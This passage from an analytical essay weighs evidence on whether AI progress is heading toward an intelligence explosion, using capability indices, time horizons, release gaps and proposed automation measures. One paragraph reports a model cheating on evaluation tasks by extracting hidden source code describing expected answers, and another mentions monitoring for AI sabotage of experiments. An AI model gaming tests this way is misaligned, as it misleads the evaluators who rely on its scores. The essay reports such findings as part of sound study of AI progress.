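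People also differ widely in ability. Walsh asks whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the most intelligent one before runaway growth began. Slate Star Codex cites Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took roughly fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. The last part of the climb was much faster in Go, where programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion. METR's horizons also depend on which people it times. Most are skilled contractors who are new to the project, and leading engineers would be faster.

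"Human level" is therefore a reasonable description of a band of performance at one task, but a poor name for a stage in the development of AI as a whole. Using it that way can make steady progress look like a takeoff. Suppose AI passes people in ten abilities, one each year, and needs another three years to get far ahead in each. If AGI means matching people in all ten, it arrives in year 10, and by year 12 AI is far ahead in nine of them. Superintelligence would seem to follow AGI in two years, though no ability had improved any faster than before. If AGI meant matching people in only seven abilities, the gap would be five years.

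None of this rules out an intelligence explosion, because AI could surpass people at AI research before it matches them elsewhere. Software research doesn't require physical tasks such as making coffee, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast puts the superhuman researcher before general superintelligence. The harder problem is that AI's abilities are also uneven within AI research. Designing useful evaluations is part of that research, and METR's test suggests that models are still bad at it.

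An explosion could begin anyway if AI's strengths made up for its weaknesses. A system with poor judgement could test a hundred ideas instead of choosing the best one, if each test was quick and used few resources. But Ord thinks that even unlimited efficiency might leave AI below people in fields where nobody has a clean way to grade the answers. In that case, AI could go through an explosion in AI research and still be below the human level at other things.

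## Which observations would tell the paths apart

Over the next few years, an explosion confined to AI research would look different from a slow rise across the whole economy, and people already measure some of the relevant quantities. However, Ord showed that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether progress will ever become infinite.

### What to expect on each path

The table gives a simple version of each path. The row for enhanced humans leaves out brain emulations, which could improve at machine speed. The row for networks covers only networks with many independent contributors, because one company's private collective of AI copies would look much like a single sequence from the outside.

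| Path | Capability at fixed compute | Generation time | Leader's margin over followers | Human share of research work | Chip output | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sequence | Rises ever faster | Keeps shrinking | Widens | Falls to almost nothing | Stays near its trend at first | Changes late, then jumps |
| Enhanced humans | Rises slowly | Years or decades | Depends on who can pay | Stays high | Stays near its trend | Rises slowly |
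| Networks | Rises as sharing improves | Short, with many overlapping improvements | Stays narrow | Falls, but people stay involved | Grows with demand | Rises gradually |
| Several loops | Surges, may stall, then surges again | Months for software, years for factories | Widens only if the software loop is strong | Falls in software first, chipmaking later | Accelerates once robots build factories | Accelerates with industry |
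| Gradual acceleration | Rises a little faster each year | Shrinks slowly | Stays narrow | Falls steadily | Grows steadily faster | Rises well before superintelligence |
| Levelling off | Rises more and more slowly | Stops shrinking | Narrows as followers catch up | Settles well above zero | Slows as demand weakens | Stays near normal |

Ord expects self-improvement to widen the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, and to enlarge the jump from one release to the next. But the capability gap can widen even if the lag in time stays the same. Suppose leading models gain 14 points a year on some index and a follower is always six months behind. The gap is 7 points. If both double their pace, the gap grows to 14 points, but the follower is still six months behind. A lengthening lag is therefore better evidence than a widening capability gap that one company is accelerating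 alone.

Dramatic news about automation can be weak evidence about the path, because some observations fit nearly every path. To take invented numbers, suppose someone considers the single sequence and gradual acceleration equally likely. They think the human share of research has a 95 per cent chance of falling on the single sequence and a 90 per cent chance on gradual acceleration, so seeing it fall raises their probability of the single sequence only from 50 to 51 per cent. If they give a lengthening lag a 60 per cent chance on the single sequence and 15 per cent on gradual acceleration, seeing that lag alone would raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

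Ordinary economic growth is also ambiguous, because it is consistent with enhanced humans, with levelling off and with the early part of a single sequence. The order of events separates the paths better. A surge in AI progress while chip output and the economy stayed on trend would favour a single sequence driven by software. A surge that stalled until new chips arrived would favour several loops. If the economy sped up greatly while people still did much of the research, that would favour gradual acceleration.

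### How fast capability is rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best public measure of the overall pace of AI progress. Epoch AI found that record scores had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. Extending the record trend to 12 November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90 per cent range from 164.5 to 174.1.

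On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score is well above the old trend line, though still just inside the range that trend allowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that AI's contribution to research could be accelerating progress, but they call the score "just one data point".

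The index has an arbitrary scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Epoch also refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can change earlier scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, three points below its November score. That revision is more than half of Fable 5.2's record margin.

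A change in the pace of AI progress doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimated that frontier capabilities improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards, and found a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so they are consistent with any path on which people can still find a better method.

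Capability at fixed compute is closer to what the theories describe. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need around six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. This is close to Chan, Winter and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months, which is equivalent to a factor of 6.3 a year. But a high rate fits several paths. A rising rate would help distinguish them, but neither figure can show whether the rate is rising because each is an average over a period.

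Such estimates can also count gains from more compute as gains from software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times as large. Moving from the small runs to the large ones would therefore make the transformer's advantage look about four times as big without any improvement in software. Efficiency can also keep improving while the best achievable score stays the same.

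Time horizons seem to be growing faster than they used to. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about six and a half months over the whole record and a little over four months since 2023. Faisal reports that METR's November update put the horizon at about a working week and its doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Shrinking doubling times are a sign of super-exponential growth, but these periods overlap and METR changed its tasks between measurements. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

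Long horizons are also hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier set take people 16 hours or longer. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. The November set includes much longer tasks, which eases the shortage but doesn't address the cheating.

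### Generation time and the leader's margin

Epoch's data give a rough idea of how quickly new generations arrive. After OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, the next six record-setting models came 65 days apart on average. The six after that, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, came 41 days apart. The average gain per record fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0 points. Vinge predicted shorter intervals, while Modis would expect smaller steps as a technology nears its limit. But a single score can be off by about three points, so the fall in the average gain is too small to show which of them is right.

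Records pass between companies, so a new record isn't the same as a new generation. The main models in OpenAI's series from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 arrived 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 and 77 days apart, so the gaps didn't steadily shorten. Some releases may also be modest updates, and a company can hold back a finished model or rush one out to match a rival. The time that matters for an explosion runs from when researchers start using one model to when they start using its successor, and companies don't publish those dates.

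Fable 5.2's five-point lead equaled a little over four months of progress at the earlier trend. It didn't last long in public, as Hong reported on 17 November that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Which model leads can also depend on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee found that it led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Software engineering probably matters more for a feedback loop in AI research.

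Ord's expectation of larger jumps has some support. Epoch's scores rose by less than two points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and then by about ten to Fable 5.2. One large step after a small one could be chance, and revisions to the index could change the size of both steps. Ord's expectation would be much harder to dismiss if the next few steps were also as large as the last one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, about a month after the first model to beat R1's score came out. DeepSeek's lag by this measure was seven and a half months in December 2025 and eight and a half in April 2026. But Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by Moonshot, another Chinese company, was only about four and a half months behind, with an uncertainty of about two months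 either way because its score is inexact.

Chinese developers' lag grew after early 2025 but hasn't kept growing, which is mild evidence against the idea that one company is already far ahead of the rest. Chinese developers have stayed this close even though, according to Bogaart and colleagues, China has received only about 10 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, compared with 72 per cent for the United States.

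The measure would be slow to detect a breakaway, though. Nobody can know the lag behind Fable 5.2 until an open-weight model scores 174. If a leader began to pull away today, followers would still pass its older scores on schedule for months. Public scores also leave out models that companies use only internally.

### Research work, chips and the economy

OpenAI's agents now work more hours than its research staff, and METR thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but neither finding directly measures the human share of research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a test in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight,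 a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The difference is striking because Anthropic released the two models only four months apart. But the result comes from a small pilot with one task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure. The trial also compares one AI with another, so it doesn't show how much of the work people still did.

Epoch has tested how much of its own work AI could take over. In February, one of its researchers tried AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) later gave several models a wider range of the organisation's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65 per cent on average, and November's stronger models still did not meet the standard for an employee. People's share of such work is probably falling, but employers still need them.

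Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They suggest that any further slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. The useful work that chips can do is growing faster than raw computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

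This growth fits most of the paths because investment by people can explain it. If machines were starting to build other machines, chip output should accelerate while each new factory and data centre needs fewer workers.

World output is still growing by a little under 3 per cent a year, far below the 19 per cent that Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires. That counts against gradual acceleration only if superintelligence is close, since otherwise the economy still has time to speed up first. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its success on benchmarks. They suggest this is partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests. AI's effect on employment is harder to interpret than output, because a company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, and counts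 of layoffs leave out people whom companies would otherwise have hired.

### AI 2027 against the record

*AI 2027* made dated forecasts, so people could begin testing it within months. It forecast that by the end of August 2025 AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults. That month, commenters under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared the forecast with the results so far. The best score was about 75 per cent, up from roughly 64 when *AI 2027* came out, so AI had made about half the expected gain.

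The scenario's forecast for time horizons was further off. By one commenter's reading, its super-exponential curve implied that by the end of 2025 AI would complete tasks of about four hours 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes in August 2025. Even at the faster doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would not have reached four hours until the summer of 2026, about seven months late.

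Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also found that progress that year was slower than it might have been. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon, at 50 per cent reliability, by August, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. Progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps. By February 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, so a fast scenario that had looked wrong in August was only about six months late.

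The scenario was better at forecasting how much AI would speed up research. In it, AI makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI has made overall progress about 60 per cent faster since October 2025, or roughly 25 per cent if AI deserves only the smaller share of credit that Tadepalli argues for. In either case, software progress would have sped up by more than overall progress. The forecast was therefore reasonable, although the estimates are too rough to call it accurate.

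The central forecasts are still unresolved. One is that a superhuman coder will arrive in March 2027. That looks early, because current systems still fail many routine research tasks, though coding is among their strongest skills.

So far the record is mostly evidence about pace. Someone who expected gradual acceleration could have made nearly the same forecasts for 2025 and 2026 as *AI 2027*. The forecasts would differ after the arrival of a superhuman coder, when *AI 2027* expects superintelligence within about a year. If a superhuman coder arrived on time but the next milestone took three years, the scenario would have been wrong about the explosion despite predicting the coder's date correctly.

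### The symptoms Vinge listed

One of the signs Vinge expected as the singularity approached was that machines would take over higher- and higher-level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Machines are clearly taking over higher-level jobs in programming and mathematics, and freelance work may be following. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, while the other models in the comparison scored between about 18 and 21 per cent. But Epoch's tests suggest that an AI able to do many of the tasks in a job is still some way from being able to do the whole job.

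Vinge also thought that predictions of true technological unemployment would finally come true. They haven't yet on any large scale. One likely reason is that when an AI does only part of a job well, the employer still needs someone for the rest. People who lose their jobs may also take worse-paid ones, so wages could fall before unemployment rises.

Another symptom Vinge predicted was that ideas would spread ever faster and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. AI research fits this well. DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model just over four months after OpenAI introduced the first ones. AI tools have spread quickly too, and biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised systems such as AlphaFold, according to Bogaart and colleagues. One counterexample is Vinge's idea itself, which took more than thirty years to win support from the chief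 scientist of a leading AI company. But the Internet was already speeding up the spread of ideas, so this symptom would probably have appeared even without much progress in AI.

The last symptom is surprise, even among researchers. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The horizon reached about 12 hours by February and a working week, or about 40 hours, by November. But Greenblatt had nearly the opposite experience in 2025, so slow progress has surprised researchers too.

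Vinge imagined a more abrupt surprise, with researchers adjusting a few parameters and protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic". Nothing like that has happened. Each recent generation of AI systems was already useful, and outsiders tested it. A takeoff from here would start from systems that people had watched improve for years. That fits gradual acceleration better than a sudden awakening, although the final steps could still be very fast.

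Vinge said that a levelling off of hardware performance in the early 2000s would be a sign that no singularity was coming, but this never happened. Together, the symptoms he predicted suggest that AI is becoming powerful, but they do little to show which path it is on, because he expected them on any route to superhuman intelligence.

### What nobody is measuring yet

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. Several concern oversight, such as how often a company's monitoring catches an AI that researchers have told to sabotage experiments, how many faults AI-written work contains, and what AI may do without human approval. Others would help to tell the paths apart:

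| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI, and both together on the same research tasks | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the tasks and the people |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result | Whether software progress is accelerating | Larger training runs can look like better software |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do | Time spent isn't a measure of value |
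| How a company divides its compute | Whether more of it goes to AI doing research inside the company | Prices and customer demand also change the division |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Larger training runs raise the share too |

Companies could easily calculate compute's share of their research spending from their accounts, but it would be hard to interpret. If a company spends 90 per cent of its research budget on compute and then halves the share spent on everything else, compute's share rises only to 95 per cent. A rise in chip prices could change it by a few points without any automation.

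How a company divides its compute would be more informative, but disclosing this publicly would reveal its strategy to competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with industry-wide totals. They also want third parties to check the figures, since a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate its automation.

A more basic difficulty, they acknowledge, is that most of their measures record automation that has already happened. If people still did one essential task, such as setting the direction of research, the figures could show nearly complete automation even though progress had not accelerated much. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the figures.

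Companies have started to publish some of this information. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) records that Anthropic has reported on staff productivity, AI's role in development, the resources used, and people's ability to oversee agents. OpenAI has reported on productivity, the pace of experiments, the use of agents, and how often people must step in. Neither company has said what level on any of these measures would make it slow down.

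The most useful addition would probably be a regular record from each leading company of its software efficiency, its human and AI research labour, and the compute it has available for experiments. The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration shows why these measures are needed together. Epoch AI finds that the company's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, but that figure includes computers that serve customers. Without knowing how much compute went to experiments, outsiders can't tell how much of the faster progress came from AI labour and how much from chips.

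A company could also run an experiment in which it gives some randomly chosen research teams extra AI agents but no extra compute, gives others extra compute but no extra agents, and compares their results after a few months. If the extra agents achieved little, a shortage of chips would be a serious obstacle to a software-only explosion. METR could also repeat its fixed task with each new model. If each generation sped people up by more than the last, after adjusting for the time between releases, that would be direct evidence of a strengthening feedback loop, at least for research tasks of that kind.
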